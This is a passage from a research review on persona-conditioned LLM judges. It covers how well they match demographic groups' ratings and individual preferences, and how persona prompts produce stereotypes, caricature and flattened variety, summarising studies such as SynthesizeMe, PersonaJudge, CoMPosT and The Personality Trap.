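Xu and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate. Llama did better than the average on three of the five datasets, while the other three models did so in only one of 15 attempts. Llama had its highest correlation on politeness but still did worse than the average there. It apparently ranked the emails fairly well but rated them at the wrong level, which is consistent with the harsh ratings that *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found in other models.

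The large improvement on chatbot safety is less impressive than it looks, because the average can be a poor guess on a three-point scale. Suppose 70% of people rate every reply 1 (safe) and 30% rate it 3 (unsafe). Always answering 1 gives a lower error (0.6) than guessing the average of 1.6 (0.84), even though it doesn't distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones. Llama's correlation of 0.20 suggests that it distinguished them only weakly.

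Xu and colleagues generally found no gap in error between majority and minority groups. The exceptions included annotators without a high-school diploma on the politeness task. The researchers did not run the models without personas, so the experiment can't show whether the personas helped.

### How both results can be true

The two studies measure error in similar ways. If a judge gives one rating with certainty, the earth mover's distance between that rating and a group's ratings equals the judge's average error on the members' individual ratings. By that conversion, Llama's error of 0.778 on offensiveness corresponds to a score of 0.81.

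Average error and earth mover's distance can differ when a judge spreads its probability over several ratings. Suppose half of a group rates a comment 2 and the other half rates it 4. A judge that always answers 3 has an average error of 1. So does a judge that answers 2 and 4 equally often, because it is wrong by two points in half of the cases. The earth mover's distance is 1 for the first judge and 0 for the second. Average error therefore can't be used to tell whether a judge reproduces the variety of ratings within a group.

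More importantly, Xu and colleagues compared groups with each other, while *LLM-as-a-Demographic* compared the same group with and without a persona. If a persona raises the error for one group from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers it for another from 1.0 to 0.8, the groups end up with equal errors even though the persona made the ratings less accurate for the first group.

This can't be the whole explanation, because judges matched Black annotators less well than White ones even before the personas widened the gap. Part of that initial gap came from the small number of Black annotators per text. Xu and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it compares the judge with one rating at a time.

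Xu and colleagues' conclusion is also broader, covering five tasks and groups defined by traits such as occupation, political affiliation and trust in doctors. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found most of the harm on one task and for a few groups, so the same harm could be present in Xu and colleagues' data without changing the general pattern. Their judges also explained their answers before rating, while *LLM-as-a-Demographic* used next-word probabilities.

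### Estimating a group's view instead of answering as a member

Both studies had the model answer as a member of the group. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They argue that models can estimate these percentages better than human annotators can, including annotators from the group being estimated.

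The main test used 120 comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people had rated each comment for themselves. Other participants and the models estimated what percentage of each group would find the comment toxic. For all three groups, a single estimate from any of three GPT models had a lower error than a single human estimate. People tended to underestimate the percentages, and their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

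For women, one model estimate was also about as accurate as the average of three to five women's personal ratings. That is an easy standard to meet, because samples this small are typically off by 20–26 percentage points when a group is split 70/30.

An estimate can also be accurate without any knowledge of the group. If women and men agree about most comments, a good guess about people in general will work for both. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimated difference between two groups correlated with the real difference across comments. For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 for people estimating their own group's view and 0.34 for the best model, not a significant difference. For men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for people but only 0.05–0.08 for three of the models, which did significantly worse. Most models could therefore barely predict which comments men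 and non-binary people would see differently.

Accuracy generally fell for less common groups. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, all 16 models tested made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. But several models' errors fell as the group narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men with at most a high-school education.

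The study also provides some evidence that instruction tuning can make a model's answers more consistent but more biased. Without it, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an average bias of about 1 percentage point in its estimates for women, but its answers varied widely. The instruction-tuned version was far more consistent but had a bias of about 10 points. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* also identifies instruction tuning as a possible reason personas have unequal effects. Neither study isolates which part of that training is responsible.

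Reasoning before answering did not reliably improve the models' estimates. When a comment included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the comment's target and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic. The real figure was 89%. Amin and colleagues found that reasoning often led models to decide whether a comment met a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react. The same problem could affect preference judges, which now commonly write out their reasoning before choosing.

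### Tests that a judge can pass while ignoring a minority

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that developers can use to check whether a judge is an acceptable replacement for human annotators. The test takes three human labels for each text, replaces one at random with the judge's label and measures how much the three labels still agree. The judge passes if the evidence shows that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

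Comparing how often a judge agrees with annotators to how often annotators agree with each other favors a judge that sides with the majority. Suppose 80% of annotators consider a comment toxic and 20% don't. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a randomly chosen annotator and a judge that always answers "toxic" agree 80% of the time. Replacing a person with the judge therefore increases agreement, even though the judge never gives the minority's answer.

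Omar and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation in which two groups of annotators had different correct answers. A judge that followed only the larger group often passed, while one that followed only the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group made up most of the annotators.

They then tested models without personas on real ratings of chatbot safety. With all the annotators pooled, two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) passed the test. When they ran it separately for 13 demographic groups, Gemma passed for all of them, but Gemini and both GPT models failed for Latinx annotators. Agreement among the human annotators was low, at the minimum level that Omar and colleagues recommend for using the test, so these results are weaker evidence than the simulation.

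The same check would work for persona-conditioned judges, with each persona tested against annotators from its own group. The check requires at least three ratings of every text from each group, but the data used in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* have only about six ratings per text across all groups.

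## Predicting which of two responses a real person prefers

A judge can misjudge how offensive or polite a text is and still pick which of two replies a person prefers, and only the pick becomes a preference label. Researchers can test these picks against datasets like PRISM, in which people scored several assistant replies to their own questions. Random guessing is right half the time.

### How much a demographic profile helps

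Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, asked four models to pick which of two replies a PRISM participant would prefer, for about 1,000 pairs of replies. The models also saw the participant's question and a profile of nine attributes, including age, race, education, religion and country of residence. The researchers left out pairs that the participant had scored almost equally, replies from the same model as the judge, and refusals, which people usually dislike.

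GPT-4 did best, with 72.8% of its picks correct, and GPT-3.5 did worst, with 65.6%. Without a profile, accuracy was 68.5%, so the profile corrected a net four picks in every hundred. (The paper's caption credits this comparison to another model, Command R+, but the figure with a profile is GPT-4's.)

The details in the profile may not explain even this small gain. With only the participant's religion in the profile, GPT-4 was still right on 72.7% of pairs, as often as with all nine attributes. With only education, location and ethnicity, it was right on 70.6%. Religion may be the only attribute that helps, or any profile may change how the judge weighs the replies. Giving the judge a different participant's profile would distinguish between these explanations.

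Dong and colleagues suspected that profiles often lack the relevant facts. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in guessing what they like to drink. The researchers therefore asked each model to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and counted ratings above 80 as confident. GPT-4 was confident about only 120 of 991 pairs and got 90.8% of them right, compared with 70.3% of the rest. GPT-3.5 was confident about 773 pairs but got only 67.3% of those right, so the method depends on a capable judge. Offering a tie as a third option worked less well because the models rarely chose it.

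GPT-4 was probably confident mainly about the easy pairs. With religion as the only attribute, it was still confident about 92 pairs and got 88% of them right. Dong and colleagues explain that one PRISM reply is often so much better than the other that the choice is obvious whoever the user is. A developer who kept only confident labels would have accurate data, but for only about one pair in eight, and mostly for pairs on which people agree and a persona is least needed.

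*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* tests harder pairs, on which a persona should matter most. Its benchmark includes only people with at least five recorded comparisons, questions whose best answer could depend on the user, and pairs of replies on which five AI judges disagreed. On the PRISM part, the researchers reused the demographic prompt from Dong and colleagues, which raised accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and from 52.8% to 54.1% for one with 8 billion. The demographic profile did not help the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 54.4% without it and 53.9% with it.

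### Whether different personas make different choices

If profiles have little effect, judges with different personas will mostly pick the same reply. Zollo, Siah and colleagues measured this in *PersonalLLM* (2024) with 1,000 test prompts, each with eight replies from strong models. They had a reward model score the replies on behalf of 500 personas from Persona Hub and counted how many personas ranked each reply first.

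On close to 90% of prompts, more than half the personas had the same favourite reply. All the personas' favourites together included at least five of the eight replies on only about 30% of prompts.

Their alternative doesn't describe anyone. It starts with ten existing reward models and gives each simulated user a different set of weights:

R(user, reply) = w₁ × RM₁(reply) + w₂ × RM₂(reply) + … + w₁₀ × RM₁₀(reply)

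Most reward models rank a good reply above a bad one, but their rankings differ more when every reply is good. Among 1,000 simulated users, a majority favored the same reply on only about half of the prompts. On about 60% of prompts, at least five replies were each favored by at least one user.

Zollo and colleagues conclude that persona prompting produces less varied preferences than people have, but both populations they compared were simulated, and no people chose among the eight replies. The variety in the mixed population also depends on a parameter the researchers set, which controls the distribution they draw the weights from. A low value makes each user nearly a copy of one of the ten reward models, while a high value makes all users alike. The persona-prompted population was also half the size of the mixed one, which makes rarely chosen replies less likely to appear. In addition,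 a reward model may respond less to a persona than a chat model would.

Their one comparison with people used survey questions from OpinionQA. The mixed users matched 59 of OpinionQA's 60 demographic groups better than the language models in the original study did. This result supports the mixing method but doesn't show how much people differ in which replies they choose.

As with pairwise calibrated rewards, the simulated users don't represent named groups, so a developer can use them to test personalisation methods but not to learn what a particular group prefers. Zollo and colleagues present the benchmark as a place to test such methods and don't claim that it closely depicts human behaviour.

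### Learning from a person's past choices

A developer who has some of a person's earlier choices can give those to the judge instead. *SynthesizeMe* does this in three steps:

1. A model guesses the reason for each past choice. The method keeps the guesses that led to a correct prediction and best help to predict the person's other choices.
2. The model turns those reasons into a short persona.
3. The method selects the past choices that are most useful for predicting others, and adds them to the judge's prompt.

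The researchers tested each part separately on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| What the judge receives | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Demographic profile | 53.9% | not available |
| Running notes on the person | 54.2% | 57.6% |
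| Persona inferred from past choices | 53.8% | 53.7% |
| Selected past choices | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Inferred persona and past choices | 57.0% | 62.0% |
| Nothing about the person, but fine-tuned as a reward model | 63.5% | 71.5% |

The margins of error for the prompted judges are about 1.2 percentage points on PRISM and 4 on Chatbot Arena. Past choices helped this model, but the persona inferred from them added nothing. The persona did help the 8-billion-parameter model, raising its accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2%. Adding past choices raised it further to 61.6%. Across seven other models from three companies, the full method beat the ordinary judge in 12 of 14 tests, usually by one to three points.

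The inferred personas may be too generic to help much. PRISM participants had each written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from an assistant, and GPT-4o mini checked whether each persona matched a participant's statement. Personas from the largest Llama model matched the correct participant's statement 56% of the time and a random participant's 46–47% of the time.

The last row of the table shows a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons from the same two datasets. It beat every prompted judge without any information about the individual, and adding personas to it made no reliable difference. An ordinary judge apparently misses much of what these users have in common, and learning their shared taste improved accuracy more than learning their individual tastes did. But such a reward model gives everyone the same label for a given pair, so the most accurate predictor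 in the table would add no disagreement to a preference dataset.

Accuracy just above 50% also obscures how much people really disagree. Suppose 70% of a group prefers reply X, and a judge predicts each member's choice with 58% accuracy, whichever reply the member prefers. The share of labels for X is then 0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.42, or about 53%. The labels look more divided than the group is, and much of their variety comes from the judge's errors.

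Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *P-GenRM* that one fixed persona can't capture a person who wants short answers while driving and expressive ones at other times. Their model writes a new persona and scoring criteria for each question, using the person's past choices and any preferences they have stated. It then averages several of the resulting scores with scores based on similar users. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on personalised benchmarks, and a further gain of about 3% from the averaging.

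### Asking people for their reasons

A choice alone doesn't show whether a person liked a reply's content, length or tone, so He, Qi and colleagues (2026) also collected explanations for *PERSONAJUDGE*. They recruited 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset and choose A, B or neutral. Each annotator judged 100 pairs for helpfulness, harmlessness or both (ten annotators did both), which gave 4,200 judgments in total.

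The website logged what the annotators clicked and how long they looked at each part. Afterwards, they watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers set aside 40 of each person's judgments as examples and tested the judge on the other 60. The judge predicted whether the person would express a preference and, if so, which reply they would choose.

With three possible answers, a random guess is right a third of the time. The table gives average accuracy over four models, with one to eight examples for the personalised judges:

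| Examples given to the judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and click logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past choices and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past choices, click logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Reasons helped most, and click logs reduced accuracy. He et al. suggest that clicks are too indirectly linked to opinions, but that summaries such as total reading time might work better than raw logs. The setup they recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons, reached 58.1% accuracy on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, which is 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points above the same model without examples.

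The study includes a control that the demographic test lacked, in which the researchers replaced a person's examples with someone else's. This lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so some of the benefit came from information about the individual, not only from seeing how the task works.

However, a much simpler rule did nearly as well. It always predicts the answer that a person gives most often (A, B or neutral), without reading the replies. The personalised judge scored 1.9 points lower than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, though the helpfulness difference was not statistically significant. He and colleagues therefore describe the individual signal as genuine but modest.

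### Describing a person's values

A person's past choices take up space in a prompt and are hard to check. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compress them into a written description of the person's values. One model reads some of the person's past ratings and writes the profile. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, uses the profile to predict the person's remaining ratings.

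They measure how useful each kind of evidence is by how much it improves the predictions:

information = average log q(rating | item, evidence) − average log q(rating | item)

Here q is the probability that a trained model gives to the rating the person actually gave. Suppose this probability is typically 60% without any evidence and 66% with a person's past ratings. The information gained is log(0.66/0.60), or about 0.095. A value profile that keeps 70% of this information would raise the probability to about 64%.

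Past ratings were the most informative, followed by value profiles and then demographics. On the four largest datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the information in the ratings. Demographics added little except on political survey questions, where party and ideology are strong clues.

Those four datasets cover survey answers, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, not preferences between assistant replies. The study also included about 8,000 such preferences from PRISM. Value profiles were again more informative than demographics, but the results varied widely with how the researchers divided the data. Groups of PRISM users with similar profiles differed from one another in ways that a census profile wouldn't record, such as whether they preferred simple or comprehensive answers.

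### Who remains hard to predict

Accuracy varied more between people than between methods. In the study by He and colleagues, accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness.

People who often chose neutral were harder to predict, especially on helpfulness, where the correlation between neutral answers and accuracy was −0.89, compared with −0.27 on harmlessness. Choosing neutral seems to be a personal habit, since the ten annotators who did both tasks tended to do it about equally often in each (a correlation of 0.73). But how predictable they were on one task was only weakly related to how predictable they were on the other. Neutral answers made up 44% of harmlessness judgments and 31% of helpfulness judgments. A dataset that allows only A or B would record all of these as preferences, though the annotators expressed none.

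The other difficult group was people who disagreed with their fellow annotators. The more often someone departed from the majority, the less accurate the judge was about them on both tasks. Annotators gave a minority answer on 20–23% of items, and the judge predicted 36–37% of those answers correctly. A random choice among three answers would get 33%, so the judge had little ability to predict dissent, although, as He and colleagues point out, a judge that follows the majority would get none of them right. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants personalised labels to capture minority views.

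### How well people predict choices for a persona

Developers sometimes check a persona-conditioned judge against people who read the same persona and choose on its behalf, as in PERSONA's imitation check. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, found that these people's choices can be an unreliable standard. Thirteen raters ranked four replies to a question by how well they suited a given persona, providing 128 rankings for 96 cases.

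The researchers split each ranking of four replies into its six possible pairs. In the 20 cases with more than one rater, two raters put a pair in the same order 48.4% of the time, no better than chance. They agreed on the best reply 33% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

AI judges agreed with the human raters on 54–56% of pairs. DeepSeek, the only judge tested on all 96 cases, agreed on 53.7% (95% confidence interval 49.6% to 57.8%). The raters also disagreed with each other, so the low agreement doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. The four replies came from versions of the same small model with slightly different training, and may have been about equally good. The raters were also guessing what someone else would prefer, so their disagreement doesn't show that the people described would be equally unsure.

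DeepSeek, one of the judges, picked a different winner in 42 of the 96 cases when the researchers reversed the order of the four replies. On average, the raters ranked the version of the model whose training labels had been chosen at random last, while DeepSeek ranked it first.

In a separate test on 192 pairs from the original dataset, DeepSeek matched the persona's synthetic preference 79.2% of the time. The gap between 79% and 54% is a reason not to treat success on synthetic labels as evidence about people, although it doesn't precisely measure the difference between synthetic and human preferences because the two tests used different replies. Ding and colleagues decided against replacing human raters with any of the judges they tested.

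### What the better methods cost

Every method that clearly improved on demographics needs data from real people, which persona prompting was supposed to make unnecessary. A small amount can be enough. In the study by He and colleagues, accuracy stopped rising after about four examples. On Chatbot Arena, *SynthesizeMe* beat the ordinary judge with five past choices per person, and each further choice added about 0.8 points. PRISM participants in the *SynthesizeMe* benchmark had a median of 22 usable comparisons each.

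He and colleagues estimate that collecting reasons takes roughly five times as long per item as recording clicks. They recommend collecting reasons where accuracy matters most, such as in safety or fairness audits.

Past choices could also reduce the problem of a panel's labels going out of date. Once a judge has a person's examples, it can label replies from a new model without asking that person again. The tests haven't shown that this works, because they took the examples and the new pairs from the same datasets. People's preferences may differ when the replies come from a much better model.

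A judge that relies on past choices can only stand in for people whose choices have already been collected, so a developer can't create one from a one-sentence description of an invented rural farmer. If a panel leaves out a group, the personalised judges built from it will too. Value profiles also raise a privacy concern. Sorensen and colleagues note that a profile is a guess about beliefs that a person may not want to reveal, and they suggest letting people write or edit their own.

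A compromise is to use AI labels for most pairs and buy human labels where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Ding and colleagues find those pairs by comparing a small judge with three stronger models. If the judge puts the chance that a persona prefers A at p, and the stronger models' average estimate is μ, the expected squared error is

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

When both estimates are 0.9, the error is 0.09. When the judge's estimate is 0.9 and the stronger models' average is 0.3, the error is 0.57. The second pair is therefore a much better use of the budget. The method can also give extra weight to personas whose labels are currently poor, or to a group the developer chooses.

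With "human" labels for 20% of pairs, this method recovered 75–86% of the improvement in predicting preferences that training on entirely correct labels would have brought. However, those "human" labels were the dataset's synthetic ones. The method also depends on the stronger models making different mistakes from the small judge. If all four models share a stereotype about farmers, the formula will give the pairs it affects a low error, and the developer won't have them checked.

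Choosing whom to ask also involves a trade-off. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the personas, that group received more than a third of the budget. The measured quality of the group's labels rose by 9–10 points, but the average across all personas and the score of the worst-represented tenth fell.

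## Stereotype and flattening in what personas write

A preference label records only which response a persona chose. When a model writes as a persona, the text also shows what the model associates with the persona's group, so most research on stereotyping in personas uses free text. The findings apply directly to datasets such as PERSONA, in which GPT-4 writes the preferred response, but less clearly to a judge that outputs only "A" or "B".

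### Stereotype, caricature and flattening

A stereotype is a generalisation about a social category, such as the association of women with housework. Caricature and flattening often accompany stereotypes, but each can occur without the others. Suppose a model takes on the persona of a farmer and writes 100 comments on the fuel tax. If many express distrust of experts because the model associates that with farmers, they contain a stereotype. If they are mainly about life on the farm and barely mention the tax, they are caricatures. If nearly all oppose the tax for the same reason, the model has flattened the group, even if that reason is common among real farmers.

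Researchers measure the three differently:

| Fault | Common measure in free text |
|---|---|
| Stereotype | Words that appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in a reference group's |
| Caricature | How closely the text resembles what the persona writes when it has no topic |
| Flattening | How similar the texts from one persona are to each other, compared with texts from real members |

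Only the last measure requires text from real people. The other two can therefore mistake a real difference between groups for a fault.

### How CoMPosT detects caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, introduced an early test for caricature. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, the four things that define a simulation. The test has three steps:

1. The model writes 100 texts for each of three prompts. For example, it comments on computers as a nonbinary person, comments on computers as "a person", and comments as a nonbinary person with no topic given. The second and third sets serve as defaults.
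2. A classifier learns to distinguish the nonbinary persona's comments on computers from those of "a person". It trains on 80% of the texts and sorts the remaining 20%. If it is right only half the time, as guessing would be, the persona has not noticeably changed the text and there is no caricature.
3. The researchers find the words that best distinguish the two defaults. They use these words to build a direction from "topic" to "persona" in a space that represents the meaning of texts, then measure where the persona's comments on computers fall.

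The third step is necessary because a difference alone is not caricature, since real groups also differ. It gives an exaggeration score:

(c(persona and topic) − c(topic only)) / (c(persona only) − c(topic only))

Here c is the average similarity of a set of texts to the persona end of the direction. If c is 0.1 for "a person" writing about computers, 0.5 for the nonbinary persona with no topic, and 0.4 for the nonbinary persona writing about computers, the score is (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1), or 0.75. A score of 0 means that the persona writes about computers as "a person" does, and 1 means that it writes as if it had no topic.

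Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 15 personas, first writing comments in an online forum and then answering contentious survey questions as interviewees. The classifier beat chance for every persona. In the forum, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. When asked about computers and electronics, the nonbinary persona wrote mostly about identity.

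Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships and finance produced the most caricature. Exaggeration fell as the health topic was made more specific. This may be because a vague prompt gives the model little to write about except the persona. If the same is true of judging, personas could distort labels most on general, everyday questions, where groups probably differ least.

The test compares GPT-4's output only with other GPT-4 output, so an accurate persona will get a higher score if members of the group really do mention their identity more often than other people. The test can also miss stereotypes. The woman persona scored low, but when given no topic, it produced text about things like being pleased with a new vacuum cleaner.

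### Comparing personas with members and outsiders

Wang and colleagues collected the human texts that *CoMPosT* lacked. They recruited 3,200 people for a study of 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability or a combination of race and gender. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they thought a member would. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, then gave 100 answers to each question as a member of the group.

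One question was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Others were about political views or involved a labelling task, such as explaining whether a message was toxic. The researchers removed phrases that named the identity, such as "as a woman", so that they could not make two answers look alike.

They then tested whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. One measure finds the nearest member answer and the nearest outsider answer to each model answer and compares the two distances. The other five use shared words, overall meaning or positions on a five-point scale. With six measures and four models, there were 24 comparisons for each question. The table shows how many found the model significantly closer to the outsiders:

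| Persona | Life in America (one question) | Politics (two questions) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On politics, the woman and Generation Z personas were also closer to outsiders in just over half of the comparisons. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. A blind person asked about immigration has little reason to think of this first, though someone imitating a blind person might.

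A language model may have written some of the human answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and judged that a model had probably written eight of the outsiders' answers for women but none of the women's own. For non-binary people, the counts were six of the outsiders' answers and two of the group's own. The researchers kept these answers in the data. Even a few could make a model look more like the outsiders, especially on a measure based on the nearest answer. They are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because they would hardly change measures that average over all the answers.

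Wang and colleagues attribute the resemblance to training text, which rarely identifies its author and may describe a group from outside. This could explain why the White persona did so badly on the question about life in America. White Americans rarely comment on their own race, so text that calls someone White often comes from other people. The situation is different for non-binary and blind people, whom outsiders frequently discuss.

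If this explanation is right, giving personas names might help, because names often accompany the text that people write. A model told that it is "Darnell Pierre" might draw on more of what Black men have written than a model told that it is "a Black man". Names often moved the Black personas' answers closer to those of Black participants, although not all the way, and there were exceptions such as Black men on Llama 2. Names helped White personas less, which suggests that missing author identities are not the only cause, unless a name such as Emily Miller is a weak signal of race.

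### Variety within a group

The models' answers were also less varied than the members' on nearly every measure. A hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points on the scale. That comparison is slightly uneven, because participants placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. But the models' answers also differed less from one another in wording and meaning, and those measures did not depend on GPT-3.5's classifications.

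When asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote about the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. One participant, by contrast, described identifying as transmasculine and using both he/him and they/them.

Wang and colleagues tried to restore variety by raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less probable words more often. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did. They exceeded human variety only on the measure that counts unusual words and word pairs, which nonsense naturally contains.

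A developer who only wants more varied answers may not need demographic personas. The researchers compared these with personas based on personality types, star signs, political leanings or short invented descriptions that mentioned things like pets and favourite meals. The invented descriptions generally produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models, partly because the answers repeated details from them. Such personas also avoid attributing invented opinions to a real group. But more varied answers do not guarantee more varied preference labels. In *PersonalLLM*, for example, the Persona Hub personas mostly favoured the same replies.

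### Names, labels and interview formats

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested the wording of persona prompts more systematically. They reviewed 47 papers and identified three common ways to assign a role: telling the model "You are" the person, asking it to "think of" the person, or starting an interview in which the person has already answered questions about race and gender. They combined these with three ways to indicate the group: a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a label ("a Hispanic woman"), or a label with its category ("a person of gender 'female'").

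In one study, five instruction-tuned models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. To detect possible stereotypes, the researchers counted "marked" words, which appear significantly more often in texts for one group than in texts for a White or male reference group. They measured variety by the average distance in meaning between texts for the same group.

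Nonbinary personas did worst on both measures, and Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also did badly. "Resilience" and "strength" were typical of Black personas, "faith" of Middle Eastern ones, and "heritage" of non-White personas in general. Not every marked word is a stereotype, but Lutz and colleagues argue that race and gender alone should not determine how people describe themselves, and cite evidence that these traits seldom do in real life.

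Names and interviews both reduced the number of marked words in every model and increased variety in most. They also usually stopped models from switching language. When asked in English to "think of" a person with an explicit Hispanic label, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in another language, compared with none in the interview format. But Llama 3.1 8B switched more often in an interview (12.6%) than when told "You are" the person (8.3%).

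A lower count of marked words could also mean that the model failed to recognise the group. Some models took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and one described a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. Survey answers provide a check, because a name that conveys the group well should bring the model's answers closer to the group's. The table shows the average distance between the model's answers and real answers on 100 OpinionQA questions for OLMo 2 7B, the model that came closest. Lower is better, and random answers score 0.25.

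| How the prompt indicates the group | "You are" | "Think of" | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and surname | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Label | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Category and label | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Names reduced stereotyped wording but did not make this model's opinions more accurate. The interview format reduced stereotyped wording and improved accuracy when it explicitly stated the person's race and gender, so the evidence for it is stronger. But *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found that an interview format made instruction-tuned judges' ratings less accurate, so a developer would need to test it on preference labels before relying on it. The survey data also have no nonbinary or Middle Eastern category, so the accuracy check excludes two of the groups with the most stereotyped text.

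Larger models did not do better. Text from Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had the most marked words and the least variety, and both models matched the survey answers less closely than random answers did. Llama put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases. It was good at identifying a group's majority opinion, but its answers left out almost everyone who disagreed.

### Stereotypes in generated profiles

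In these studies, the researchers chose the identity and the model wrote the text. A model can also introduce stereotypes earlier, when it invents the people who will act as judges. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test and asked them to describe a person who matched each set, including the person's age, gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. GPT-4o had generated the test answers in an earlier study.

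The resulting populations were mostly young, white and American. Average ages ranged from 28 to 32, and no persona was Muslim or Jewish. About 99% of GPT-4o's personas were white, and all of Llama 3.2 3B's were white heterosexual men. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the main exception on race: about 35% of its personas were Asian.

The researchers then changed the test answers to give every persona the maximum score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. This changed the personas' identities dramatically in two models:

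| Model | Non-binary, original answers | Non-binary, maximum psychoticism | LGBTQ+, original answers | LGBTQ+, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 89% | 30% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 97% | 3% | 99% |

Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking high psychoticism with LGBTQ+ identity, and worry that the models treat these identities as pathological. The other three models hardly changed in this respect, and Llama 3.1 70B instead increased its share of men from 78% to 94%. The association therefore depends on the model, and it appeared under an extreme condition that few real populations would resemble.

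Giving the personas the same personality test again, a common check, would not have revealed the problem. Their scores mostly stayed close to the originals, so a developer could conclude that the personas were faithful to their assigned personalities without noticing that nearly all the most antisocial ones were non-binary.

PERSONA and Nemotron-Personas avoid this route because they take basic traits from census data, but similar associations could appear in the parts of a profile that a model fills in.

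### What free text shows about a judge that only chooses

Some of these faults cannot appear when a persona only picks between responses. GPT-4, prompted to write as a Black woman, began some social media comments with "Hey sis", but a judge that outputs only "A" or "B" produces no such wording. Wang and colleagues also found no tendency for personas to resemble outsiders on the labelling tasks, where personas changed the answers very little. They consider identity prompts less harmful for such tasks and think they may be acceptable when a dataset would cost too much to label by hand.

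Flattening, by contrast, also appears when models only choose between fixed answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, had a Llama model answer the World Values Survey as 2,000 real respondents from three socioeconomic groups. They measured how separate the groups were with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and approaches 1 when each group is compact and separate. The score was −0.02 for people and 0.19 for the personas.

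Telling the model to avoid stereotypes did not reliably help. On a British survey, this instruction widened the gap in within-group variety for two models and narrowed it only slightly for a third. Giving each persona a real respondent's life events, both in the prompt and through a small amount of extra training, reduced the gap by 25–37% compared with a demographic profile. A control with random events achieved between a third and a half of that reduction, so some of the benefit came from more varied material. The models also always gave their most probable answer in this test, which reduces variety by itself.

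*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports similar flattening within political parties. In one dataset, the spread of answers among personas from the same party was about 60% of the human level for a Gemma model and less than half for a GPT model. Neither instructions to be diverse nor adjustments to match the human totals fixed this. The personas' views on different issues were still 1.5 to 2.4 times as strongly linked as people's, so a persona's view on one issue predicted its views on others too well.

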